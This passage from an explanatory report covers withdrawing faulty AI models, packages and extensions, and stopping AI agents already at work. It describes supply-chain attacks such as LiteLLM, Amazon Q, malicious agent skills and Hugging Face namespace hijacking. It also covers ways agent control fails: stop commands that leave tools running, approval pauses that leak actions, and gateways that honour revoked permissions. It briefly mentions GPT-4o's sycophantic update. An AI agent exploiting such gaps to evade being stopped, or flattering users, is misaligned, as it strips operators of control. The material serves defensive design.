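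A lease also ends nothing unless the device enforces its expiry date, which PCs don't do for the 2011 Windows boot certificate.

### What happened with web certificates

Web browsers have long used both designs on a very large scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority. Anyone who steals the site's private key can impersonate the site for as long as browsers accept the certificate. The authority can revoke the certificate, but news of the revocation then has to reach every browser. The certificate also has an expiry date, which browsers enforce, so it works like a lease.

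#### Lists and online checks

Certificate authorities publish lists of the serial numbers of certificates they have revoked. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, there are about 3,000 active lists totalling 300 megabytes, and a browser would have to download them repeatedly to keep its copies current. No browser downloads them all every day.

The alternative was for the browser to ask the authority about each certificate it encountered, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The authority sent back a signed answer that was typically valid for a few days. If browsers rejected certificates whenever no answer came, a breakdown at one authority could make a huge number of working websites unreachable. So browsers generally accepted a certificate when they got no answer.

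That decision removed most of the protection, because the checks often failed during an attack, when they were needed most. To use a stolen key, a thief usually has to get between the visitor and the real website, and from there can often block the browser's request to the authority. The browser then gets no answer and lets the visitor through.

The checks also delayed new connections for everyone else, typically by 100 milliseconds in Mozilla's measurements. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, stopped answering OCSP requests on 6 August 2025. Each request revealed to the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. At its peak earlier that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, postponed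 its end of support for OCSP to 1 May 2026 because some users still depended on it and asked for more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

A carmaker could make the same mistake by having each car request permission before starting the sign reader, then letting it start if no reply comes. Every withdrawn version would stop in tests with a good connection, but cars without a signal, such as those in underground garages, would keep running them.

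#### Sending the list to the browser

Browsers now rely more on lists they receive in advance. Chrome receives a selection of revoked certificates called a CRLSet. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says these sets are the main way to block certificates quickly in an emergency and that Chrome does not generally make online checks. Mozilla, which makes the competing browser Firefox, calculates that recent CRLSets contained about 35,000 of the four million revoked certificates, or about 1 per cent.

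In 2025 Mozilla turned on a more complete system, CRLite, for all desktop Firefox users. It compresses all the revocations of publicly logged certificates into an average download of 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks each certificate against it without contacting an outside service. As CRLite came to handle 80 per cent of checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla then announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for the most basic certificates, which confirm only that someone controls a web address.

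Mozilla argues for including every revocation because nobody can reliably identify the dangerous ones. About half give no reason, and some of those probably involve a security problem that the certificate's owner preferred not to mention. An operator building a deny list of AI components might face the same difficulty if its suppliers withdraw versions without saying why.

Even if the list is complete, an offline device has only the last copy it received. Edge uses Chrome's lists, and *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) explains that a PC that never goes online gets a newer one only when someone installs a newer browser. This does little harm for most people, since an offline browser can't open a website with a revoked certificate anyway, but an offline car can still misread a road sign. Delivering a list in advance therefore protects browsers better than it would protect cars,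 so the carmaker needs leases more than Mozilla does.

#### Shorter certificates

Web certificates, which expire like leases, are also getting shorter. The industry's limit on certificate life was 398 days until March 2026, when it fell to 200. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029, according to the University of Wisconsin's *SSL/TLS Certificate*.

In January 2026, Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority according to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), began offering all its users certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (2026) describes revocation as "an unreliable system" that can leave people exposed until a certificate expires. That exposure can last 13 times as long with a 90-day certificate as with a 160-hour one.

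The short certificates are optional, though, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. In July 2026 the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026). It chose 90 days in 2015 because that was short enough to encourage website owners to automate renewal but long enough to renew by hand. It will shorten the default in two steps now that renewal software has become more common.

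Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* advises renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life. In the notation above, *R* is two-thirds of *L*, which leaves a third of *L* to deal with a failed renewal.

| Lifetime | Status at Let's Encrypt | Renew after about | Time left if renewal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Default until February 2027 | 60 days | 30 days |
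| 64 days | Default from 10 February 2027 | 43 days | 21 days |
| 45 days | Optional since May 2026, default from 16 February 2028 | 30 days | 15 days |
| 160 hours | Optional | 107 hours | 53 hours |

A website owner who renews certificates by hand can cope with 30 days' warning, but 53 hours might fall entirely within a weekend. Even automated renewal can fail when certificate lifetimes get shorter. A program set to renew every 60 days works with 90-day certificates, but would leave a site without a valid certificate for 15 days once they last only 45. Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026) reports that Let's Encrypt advises administrators to search their scripts for such fixed intervals, use software that lets the authority tell each site when to renew, and set up alerts for renewals that fail.

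The carmaker could introduce leases in the same gradual way. It might start with 30 days, count how many healthy cars fail to renew, fix the causes, and only then shorten the lease to 72 hours. If it started with 72 hours, its own mistakes might switch off more sign readers than any dangerous version would.

### When stopping is dangerous

A driver can read the road signs if the speed-limit display goes blank, but if the same model controls the speed of a driverless car, switching it off on a motorway could cause a crash. A component that fails closed therefore needs a safe way to stop, and the right one depends on what the device is doing at the time.

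| Component | Danger if it stops at once | Safer response when the lease ends |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit display | Very little | Switch off immediately |
| Driving system of a robotaxi | The car stands still in a moving lane | Accept no new passengers, finish the trip or pull over, then stay parked |
| Model that adjusts an insulin pump | The patient gets no insulin | Sound an alarm and deliver a fixed rate set by a doctor |
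| Model that steers a warehouse robot | The robot blocks an aisle or drops its load | Put the load down and return to its bay |

The robotaxi and the warehouse robot stop at the next safe point, so a withdrawn version can run for longer. If a device needs at most *S* to reach a safe point, it stops no later than *L* + *S* after its last renewal. A robotaxi with a 72-hour lease and a one-hour limit for finishing a trip could run the withdrawn version for 73 hours. The operator has to set that limit, because a car that can always accept another passenger might never reach a safe point.

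The insulin pump goes into a **reduced mode**, which does the essential part of its job by simpler means. The reduced mode must not depend on the component that the operator has withdrawn. If a robotaxi needs version 4.2 to find a place to pull over, it will be using the faulty model during the manoeuvre meant to protect passengers from that model. The operator also has to test the reduced mode regularly, since devices may go for years without using it and then all need it at the same time.

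A person can sometimes take over the missing function. When Tesla switched off automatic emergency braking, for example, drivers could still brake manually. But a robotaxi has no driver, and a sleeping patient with an insulin pump can't act until the alarm wakes them.

Some devices have no convenient stopping point. For example, a model that adjusts a ventilator in intensive care may run for weeks without a break. The device should warn staff many hours before the lease ends so that a nurse can switch the ventilator to manual settings. If nobody comes, the ventilator should keep the patient breathing on its last safe manual settings instead of shutting down.

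#### Most lapses are false alarms

A device can't determine from an expired lease why it could not renew. The operator may have withdrawn the software, but far more often the device just has no signal. Suppose leases expire on 200 of the carmaker's cars on an average day for ordinary reasons, and the carmaker has to revoke a version once in two years, when 1,500 cars are offline. Over those two years, 146,000 leases would expire needlessly and 1,500 expiries would stop a dangerous version, or about one in a hundred of the total.

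The response to an expired lease should therefore be mild enough to repeat thousands of times without hurting anyone. A direct order can be more drastic, because the operator knows what is wrong. If a driving system starts to ignore red lights, the operator can tell every car in contact to pull over immediately, while cars out of contact finish their current trips and then stop once their leases end. The operator might also give the most dangerous components shorter leases. A robotaxi's driving system could have a one-hour lease, since the company needs to stay in contact with its cars anyway, and the speed-limit display could have a 30-day lease.

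With a one-hour lease, however, a 40-minute breakdown at the operator would begin to take healthy robotaxis off the road. If they all pulled over within the next 20 minutes, they could block streets and hold up ambulances. The operator can reduce this risk by running renewal services in separate data centres with different suppliers. It can also keep an emergency key offline, so that its staff can sign an extension for the whole fleet and distribute it by another route. The extension has to list the versions it covers, because one that renewed every lease could let version 4.2 run again.

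## Withdrawing a published model, package or extension

The carmaker can build a lease into its cars before selling them, but the company that posted the sign reader's files online has no similar control over the people who downloaded them. It published the files through a registry, a public catalogue from which people and programs download software. The company's options for dealing with version 4.2 depend on the registry's rules and on whether the program that installed the files ever contacts the registry again.

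### What a registry can do

A registry can hide an entry from searches, mark a version so that installers select another, or delete the files. To reach a machine that already has the software, the registry needs a program there that keeps checking for withdrawn items. The program can uninstall the software or block it, which leaves the files on the disk but stops them from running.

PyPI is the main registry for Python packages, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. The VS Code Marketplace supplies extensions for Microsoft's code editor. Agent skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for particular tasks, and people share them on sites called skill hubs. Most of the rules below come from the registries' documentation. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes what happens on Hugging Face when an owner deletes an account, and *Demystifying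 Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes the measures available to skill hubs.

| Registry and measure | New installations | Copies already installed |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI: yank a release | Installers skip it unless someone asks for that exact version | Keep working |
| PyPI: quarantine a project | PyPI offers none of the project's files | Keep working |
| npm: deprecate a package | Downloads still work, with a warning | Keep working |
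| npm: unpublish a package | Downloads fail | Keep working |
| Hugging Face: the owner deletes the account | Downloads fail, unless someone else registers the name | Keep working, but a program that fetches the model again by name may get a stranger's |
| Chrome Web Store: remove as malware | The store stops offering it | Chrome disables it |
| Chrome Web Store: remove for another reason | The store stops offering it | Chrome warns the user, who may keep it (rule from 2023) |
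| VS Code Marketplace: put on the block list | The Marketplace stops offering it | VS Code uninstalls it |
| Skill hubs such as ClawHub: flag or hide a skill | Users see a warning or have trouble finding it | The files stay where the agent can load them |

Only the browser and editor stores can act on software that people have already installed. Chrome and VS Code run every day on the user's machine and can check for withdrawn extensions, whereas a Python installer copies the files and exits.

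### Python and JavaScript packages

Suppose the company also publishes the sign reader as a Python package and yanks version 4.2. A programmer who asks for the newest version now gets 4.1. A build server that specifies exactly 4.2 still gets it, perhaps with a warning in a log that nobody reads. Stufft (2019) intended this difference in *PEP 592*, the proposal that introduced yanking, so that people choosing a version today would not get the yanked one, but builds that already specify it would keep working.

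Letting build servers keep installing a yanked release they have pinned works well when the release merely fails on older computers. But PyPI's *Yanking* also gives a security vulnerability as a reason to yank a release, and in that case those servers are the ones that most need to stop using it. Stufft's proposal permits installers to refuse yanked releases altogether but doesn't require it.

PyPI's administrators can quarantine a whole project if they suspect it is malware. Their main option used to be complete removal, which was almost impossible to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that quarantine blocks installation at once and that administrators can reverse it if the report was wrong. Between August and December 2024, they quarantined about 140 projects, cleared one and removed the others. As designed, quarantine is too broad for an established project with a single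 bad release, because it also blocks the project's good releases. If PyPI quarantined the sign reader, customers couldn't download 4.1 as a replacement.

Since August 2025, PyPI (2025) has published each project's status in a form that installers and mirrors can read. *Project Status Markers*, the standard for these statuses in the Python Packaging User Guide, forbids a registry from offering a quarantined project's files but sets no requirements for machines that already have them. An operator could cover those machines by having every server check its installed packages against PyPI's published statuses each night.

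npm makes it hard for a publisher to remove a popular package, and the reason goes back to 2016. Denbraver (2025) recounts how a programmer, after a dispute over a name, deleted all his packages, including left-pad, which was about a dozen lines long. Thousands of projects depended on it and stopped building, so npm put it back.

npm currently lets publishers remove a package within 72 hours of its release if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. A publisher whose package doesn't qualify can deprecate it, which adds a warning to each download, or ask npm to act if the package breaks npm's terms. These rules prevent a repeat of the left-pad incident, but they also mean that the more widely an unsafe package is used, the less its publisher can do alone.

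#### Two and a half hours of LiteLLM

Even a fast removal can come too late. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen token to publish versions that collected passwords and keys as soon as someone installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first complaint and 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine. The versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in that period. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a lower count of 46,996, based on the versions being available for only 46 minutes.

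Quarantine stopped further downloads, but keys had already been stolen. Anyone who had installed a bad version had to remove it and then replace every password and key it could have read.

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest. It advises programmers to record the exact version and hash of each package they use, and to set their installers to ignore releases less than, say, three days old. That delay would have avoided the bad versions of both LiteLLM and telnyx, another package the attackers altered. PyPI's automatic quarantine stopped the bad telnyx versions after 3 hours 42 minutes.

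Both precautions can delay a fix during a revocation. A server that accepts only the recorded hash of version 4.2 will reject an attacker's 4.3, but it will also reject the company's corrected 4.3 until someone updates the record. A three-day wait holds back urgent fixes too. PyPI notes that some update tools skip the wait for security fixes, and an operator should check in advance that its own tools do so.

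#### Copies held by intermediaries

Deleting the original may also leave another copy available to download. Programmers who use Google's language Go usually publish code on GitHub, but Go's standard tools download it through a Google server called a proxy. The proxy keeps every version it has served so that a program can still be built years later. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) found 2,289 malicious module versions that had passed through the proxy in a single campaign. Of those that had since disappeared from GitHub, at least 99.4 per cent were still available from the proxy.

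After the researchers reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions. The study measured what people could still download and did not count infected machines. A publisher withdrawing a model should likewise list every mirror and cloud catalogue that offers it and try to download the files from each one.

### Browser extensions

Since version 117, released in 2023, Chrome has flagged installed extensions that their developers have withdrawn from the store or that Google has removed for breaking its rules. The user can remove the extension or hide the warning and keep it, but Chrome automatically disables extensions that Google has marked as malware.

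Chrome may now go further than the 2023 rule. Android Authority reports that Chrome and Brave, a browser built on the same code, disabled the screenshot tool GoFullPage after it disappeared from the store. Brave told users that the tool had been disabled for breaching store policy. More than 11 million people used it, so a mistaken removal on that scale would do considerable harm.

An extension banned from one store may remain available in another. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft banned this malicious extension — Google promoted it anyway*, "Save image as Type" stayed in Google's store for about a year after Microsoft banned it from Edge.

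A removed extension can also return to the store. Google removed "AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI", which had over 300,000 installations, on 14 January 2026, after researchers found earlier versions copying people's chatbot conversations. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) reports that the extension was back within two weeks under the same identifier, without the copying code. Its publisher could therefore send updates to the installations that remained after the removal. On 31 July the publisher added code that opens an advertising link whenever the extension updates. This code does much less damage than the copying code, but the publisher could have sent something worse the same way.

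On 25 August the extension had 200,000 users. Netskope, which sells software for blocking such extensions, saw hundreds of people a day getting the July version, mostly because the extension was back in the store. The 200,000 therefore include an unknown number of new users, and we can't tell from the total how many of the original 300,000 kept the extension.

*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), an older study of Chrome's store, found that half of the malicious extensions had been available for 282 days or more when Google removed them. Measuring how long such extensions stay installed after removal would require following the same machines from the day of removal and excluding new installations. A company that manages its employees' browsers could do this with its own records.

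### The Amazon Q extension

VS Code has the strongest rule in the table. According to its *Extension runtime security*, a confirmed malicious extension goes on a block list, and the editor then uninstalls it from users' machines. Microsoft (2025) said in June 2025 that it had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code so far that year and removed 110. A month later, users had to take action themselves after an attack on one of the Marketplace's AI coding assistants.

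An attacker added malicious commands to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant made by Amazon's cloud company, AWS. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub token, a kind of password, in the project's build system. The token had more permissions than it needed, and the attacker used it to add code to the extension's public source files. AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), the commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. They never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error.

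The Marketplace scans and signs every extension it publishes, so version 1.84.0 presumably passed the scan and carried a valid signature even though it contained the attacker's code.

AWS cancelled and replaced the token, deleted the attacker's code from the source files, withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution and released a clean version, 1.85.0. The bad code was still on every machine with 1.84.0 installed, so AWS told users of that version to open the editor's extensions panel and click the update button. The bulletin doesn't mention the block list or remote uninstallation.

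AWS also told people to update forks, which are modified copies that others maintain. A fork has its own name and publisher, so AWS's update doesn't reach it. A company can use the hash AWS published for version 1.84.0 to find that exact file in its own software store, but a fork's package would have a different hash.

AWS also changed the wording of its notice. On 23 July it described an attempted change that had not affected end users. By 25 July it said that the malicious code had shipped with the extension and that all installations of 1.84.0 should be taken out of use. Someone who read only the first notice had little reason to hurry. A publisher who doesn't yet know whether bad code reached users should say so and ask them to update anyway, because an unnecessary update takes only a few minutes.

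AWS could show that it had stopped supplying 1.84.0 and that the attacker's code could not run. It did not publish how many machines still had that version. If the code had worked, that number would have mattered a great deal, and uninstalling the version remotely would have been better than asking users to click a button.

### Agent skills

Deleting a malicious skill may leave most of the damage in place. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, the main hub for the agent OpenClaw. Of these, 607 told the user or the agent to first install another program, which was the harmful part. Once installed, that program remains even if the hub hides the skill and the user deletes its folder.

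Another skill in the collection, "project-init", changed the agent's start-up settings so that, after a single use, every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code. To revoke such a skill, an operator has to remove its folder and everything it installed, and undo any change it made to those settings.

Banning a publisher is a weak measure on a hub where publishers can easily return under another account. In February 2026 investigators linked at least 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that publishing a skill required only one text file and an account more than a week old. An attacker with spare accounts of that age could resume publishing on the day of a ban.

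### When a stranger takes over a deleted name

Deleting a model can create a new danger if programs still request it by name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner and title, such as "RoadCo/SignReader". If the owner deletes its account, an attacker can register the owner's name and publish a malicious model under the same title. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, call this attack model namespace reuse.

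Suppose RoadCo withdraws a model that misreads signs by deleting its Hugging Face account. When a customer's server next requests "RoadCo/SignReader", it gets an error, and an engineer notices. But if an attacker has since registered "RoadCo" and uploaded a model called "SignReader", the server downloads the attacker's model without any error, and that model may contain a program for breaking into the server.

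The attack is harder to notice if the owner moved its models to another account first. Suppose RoadCo transfers the sign reader to its parent company and then deletes its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so customers see no interruption and don't change their code. Once an attacker registers "RoadCo" and recreates the model, the redirect stops, and the same requests fetch the attacker's files.

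Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned account names, uploaded models containing code that would give them remote access, and deployed those models through each service. In both tests they gained control of the environment running the model, then removed their code. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to names anyone could register.

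Google has scanned for such models every day since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it prevents customers from deploying them. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk.

A publisher can avoid the danger by keeping its account. It can still delete the weights and leave the page up with a warning and a link to the replacement. Registries can protect names more reliably by never reassigning them, which Denbraver calls a best practice. npm applies a similar rule to version numbers, so nobody can publish different contents under a number that a publisher has already used.

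Customers can protect themselves by requesting a model by commit hash as well as by name. An attacker who takes over "RoadCo" can copy the name but not the hash, so the request fails instead of delivering the wrong model. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a checked copy in the customer's own storage. That copy stays available after the publisher deletes the original, so the customer may run a withdrawn version without noticing. A private store therefore needs a deny list that someone keeps up to date with publishers' warnings.

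### Open weights after release

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them without an account, a key or a connection to the publisher. In August 2024 the AI company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from its Hugging Face page. Programs that fetched the model under Runway's name stopped working. But copies already on people's computers still worked, and other users reposted the files under different names, so programmers could often fix a broken program by changing one line.

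A publisher in this position can still reduce the number of people running the faulty version. The simplest step is a warning on the page where people found the model. It should identify the files by hash, describe the fault and include a test that people can run on modified copies. For the sign reader, the test could be ten pictures of roadworks signs with the correct answers. The warning reaches only people who return to the page, so the publisher should also write to the cloud services and companies it knows are using the model.

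The publisher can ask other sites to take down reposted copies. Large sites may agree, especially if the model is plainly dangerous, but if the original licence allows copying, the publisher may have no legal right to insist. Changing the licence is even less effective, because new terms can cover later versions but generally don't bind people who accepted the old ones. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, grants copyright permission irrevocably.

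The independence that makes recall impossible is also one of the main reasons to want open weights. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep patients' records on its own machines. It can keep working if the developer closes down or a government orders a suspension, like the one that affected every user of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also repair a fault without waiting for the developer, as the children's ward did when it fine-tuned its model on corrected doses. Outside researchers also need access to the files to trace a faulty model's descendants by comparing weights.

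The objection is that nobody can undo the release if a serious fault appears later. How much this matters depends on whether the people who have copies want the fault corrected. A carmaker has good reason to replace a model that misreads speed limits, so a warning and a corrected version may work almost as well as a recall. If the fault is that the model helps people make weapons, those who want that help will keep the old version, and others may even learn from a detailed warning which version to look for.

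Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can first offer the model only on its own servers for some months. If users find a dangerous fault in that time, the developer can still withdraw the model from everyone. However, hospitals and researchers who need the files have to wait, and the delay helps only with faults found before the weights are published. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o took days to recognise, but a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, as Waymo's did on flooded roads, may take years.

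## Stopping AI agents that are already at work

An operator that runs an AI agent on its own servers can switch off the agent's model within minutes, but any work the agent has already started at other companies can continue afterward.

### One purchase order

Suppose the hospital uses an agent to restock supplies. On Tuesday morning a ward asks for 2,000 gloves, which come in boxes of 100 at £6 a box. The agent reads 2,000 as the number of boxes and places an order for £12,000 instead of £120. An engineer notices at 10:00, after the agent has taken four steps.

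| Time | What the agent did | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reserved 2,000 boxes with a supplier | Each pallet becomes a binding sale once the supplier packs it |
| 9:05 | Gave a freight company's booking agent a credential, valid until Friday | The booking agent can hire lorries at the hospital's expense |
| 9:10 | Put a payment in the bank's queue | The bank pays £12,000 at 5 p.m. |
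| 9:15 | Set up a repeat order with an outside scheduling service | The same order goes out every Monday |

The engineer cancels the agent's task, ends its process and revokes its token, the credential it uses to log in to other companies' systems. All three confirmations arrive by 10:05. But the supplier keeps packing, and the bank will still pay at 5 p.m., because neither needs anything more from the agent.

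Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare what such signals establish. Applied to the gloves, their comparison looks like this:

| Signal | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | The system running the task accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Whether the work stopped, along with any tasks the agent had passed on |
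| Process ended | One program on the hospital's server has stopped | The reservation, the payment, the repeat order and the freight credential |
| Token revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it, systems that remember the old permission, and work accepted earlier |
| One provider reports nothing pending | That company's own list was empty when it looked | Other companies, and messages travelling between them |

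Even two such reports can leave out a message that is still in transit between the companies. Suppose the freight company checks its list at 10:09 and finds it empty. At 10:10 the supplier sends it a delivery request, which takes two minutes to arrive. At 10:11 the supplier checks its own list, which is now empty too. Both companies have reported truthfully, but the request arrives at 10:12 and the freight company then has a lorry to book.

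### Whether stop commands stop the work

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model, calls its tools and provides commands such as "cancel". *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these commands in six widely used frameworks. Most of the tests involved no language model, because they examined the framework's own behaviour. In one test, a small program starts a tool, cancels the run and then checks a log to see whether the tool acted after the cancellation.

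In all five Python frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the program had received notice that the run was cancelled. Three of the five stopped tools written so that Python can interrupt them. The sixth framework, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, did not stop even interruptible tools. The same cancel command may therefore stop some tools but not others, with no visible sign of the difference to the operator.

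Time limits were unreliable too. In four of the six frameworks, the action still took place after its deadline. OpenAI's kit avoided the problem by not allowing developers to set time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt.

The hospital might also require a manager to approve each large order. Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held up only one branch of the work, and other actions the model had planned for the same step went ahead. A rejection could therefore come too late. Khan ran live models from four companies on three tasks chosen to provoke this fault, and an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, which would hide the fault in everyday use.

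Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. With the gate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. The gate is Khan's own design, and it can't stop a tool that someone has forgotten to connect to it.

Stop commands sent to other companies' systems come with even weaker guarantees. *Airlock* (2026) lists the controls in two common standards: A2A, which agents use to give each other tasks, and MCP, which connects models to tools. Under A2A, the receiving agent attempts to cancel the task, "but success is not guaranteed", and no single command cancels every task. Under MCP, the receiver may ignore the request. These limits are reasonable, because a remote task may already be impossible to undo, but they mean the hospital can't treat the freight company's acknowledgement as evidence that no lorry is coming.

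#### A revoked token that still works

Revoking an agent's permission may take effect in some places and not in others. Many systems check permissions at gateways, programs that sit between agents and tools and keep their own copy of what each agent may do. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight gateways, four behind each of two relay servers. They cut the link between one relay and its gateways, then revoked a permission. Both relays confirmed that they had received and stored the order, but the four disconnected gateways went on accepting the old permission and let through 112 of 225 attempted actions.

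The result shows that a delivery receipt is poor evidence of a completed revocation. It can't be used to estimate how often such faults occur, because the 112 actions were all those assigned to the four cut-off gateways. In another test with a live agent, working gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation. With the link cut, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or databases 145 times.

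Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only once the issuer has recorded it, every listed gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the old permission, and a separate inspection of the files and databases has found no forbidden changes during a fixed period. If a forbidden change gets through, a later confirmation doesn't remove it from the record.

### Retiring the authority behind an order

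Zhu and Wang propose a method that covers several companies. It starts from the authority under which the agent acted. Suppose the hospital assigns the number 7 to its purchasing authority, and every credential, reservation and message created under that authority carries the number. The method has four steps.

1. **Retire the authority.** The hospital permanently records that authority 7 has ended, so nobody can issue new credentials under it. The same record fixes the list of companies that must report and the list of messages already sent. Work that other companies have already accepted continues for now.
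2. **Have every provider refuse new actions.** Each company sets up a barrier at the point where an action becomes binding. For the supplier this is the packing of a pallet, and for the bank it is the payment. After that, the company refuses anything under authority 7. It also issues a receipt for each action that it accepted before the barrier and that was still open when the authority ended or came in later.
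3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has its own identifier and must have exactly one recorded outcome: accepted, refused or expired. Merely counting messages isn't enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.
4. **Combine the reports.** Each company signs a report of what it found, and a program checks the reports against one another.

The second step stops work that the first cannot. Suppose the supplier has packed one pallet of 300 boxes when it sets up its barrier at 10:20. It issues a receipt for that pallet and refuses to pack the other 1,700 boxes.

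Some of the work may also have a second, legitimate purpose. Suppose the lorry for the gloves is also due to bring chemicals to the hospital's laboratory, which has authorised the same trip separately. Cancelling everything the purchasing agent started would leave the laboratory without its delivery. Under this method, the trip can continue if the freight company issues a new authorisation for it, rather than just relabelling the booking. The new authorisation must rest on the laboratory's own current authority and must not widen the trip's scope.

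#### Finished, not finished or indeterminate

The program returns one of three verdicts. "Finished" means that every listed company has its barrier in place and has accounted for its work, and that no message is missing. "Not finished" means that the program found something still active, such as the repeat order at the scheduling service. "Indeterminate" means that it found nothing active but lacks some of the evidence, perhaps because the bank hasn't replied. If one company still has active work and another hasn't replied, the verdict is "not finished", because the active work already proves there is a problem.

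Waiting longer never changes either of the other verdicts to "finished". Zhu and Wang justify this by comparing two situations in which the bank can neither list its queued payments nor refuse those made under authority 7. The queue is empty in one situation and contains the £12,000 payment in the other. The hospital receives the same information in both, so no method that relies on that information can give the right answer both times.

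The verdict "finished" covers only future actions at the listed companies. The hospital has still bought 300 boxes for £1,800 and must arrange their return separately. If the agent also placed an order with a company that nobody listed, the verdict doesn't cover that order.

#### The tests

Zhu and Wang tested the method on 17 cases, and all gave the outcome they had specified beforehand. The most informative cases began with an action that a worker program had already scheduled. Cancellation alone failed to stop the action in both cases. Retiring the authority without a barrier also failed to stop it. When the authority was retired with a barrier in place, the system refused the action in both cases, and it did so again after a restart and when a second program was working from outdated records.

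A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results. The researchers also altered 44 records and recalculated the hashes so that the records looked intact, and the program rejected all 44.

But Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the expected outcomes and both programs. They contacted no live provider, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a local file. The tests support the claim that the program follows its design, but they don't show that a bank or freight company could set up the barriers or would agree to. Until such companies offer them, the accurate verdict on most orders that cross company boundaries would probably be "indeterminate". The hospital would still know from that verdict to telephone the bank before 5 p.m.

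### Credentials that lapse without a signal

Short-lived credentials can limit an agent that a stop order can't reach. The hospital's server sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, that renews the agent's credentials, which expire soon after the signal stops. As with the carmaker's leases, an outage at the hospital also stops healthy agents. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 design by Saurabh Deochake that applies heartbeats to whole groups of agents.

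A credential that the agent passes on must expire too. The booking agent's credential was valid until Friday, so it would have outlasted the purchasing agent by three days. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent can delegate only part of its own permission, and the delegated part can't expire later than the original. If the purchasing agent's credential ran out at 10:30 on Tuesday, the booking agent's would expire by then too.

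When an agent's credential expires, that does not stop work a company has already accepted. The bank checked the agent's credential at 9:10 and may not check it again before paying. Zhu and Wang therefore accept expiry as evidence about the credential, if the clock is trustworthy, but still require the bank to account for the payment.

The hospital should also keep the agent's records after revoking its access, because they show who received credentials from it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that nobody confuses revoking an agent with deleting it. It describes revocation as harder for an agent than for a departing employee. Possible reasons for revoking an agent include a changed prompt, a corrupted memory and a removed tool.

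### What a replacement agent inherits

After stopping the faulty agent, the hospital may reinstall last month's version. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, warn that this can also restore old permissions. If the system identifies an agent only by the contents of its files, it can't distinguish the reinstalled version from the one whose access the hospital ended. They propose giving every installation a new identity and deciding its permissions afresh, even when the files are identical. Money spent by an earlier installation would still count as spent.

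Agents that modify themselves can also create several successors. If an agent with a budget of £100 splits into two and each copy inherits the full amount, together they can spend £200. A copy that was offline during the revocation may later try to use a permission it had saved. The system therefore has to check each action against the agent's whole line of descent. Zhu and Wang's program made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, which they designed themselves.

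#### Revoked entries in memory

A replacement agent may also read its predecessor's notes. Suppose the faulty agent saved a rule that quantities in ward requests always mean boxes. The hospital marks the rule as revoked and adds a correct one, but many memory systems keep revoked entries so that people can see what changed.

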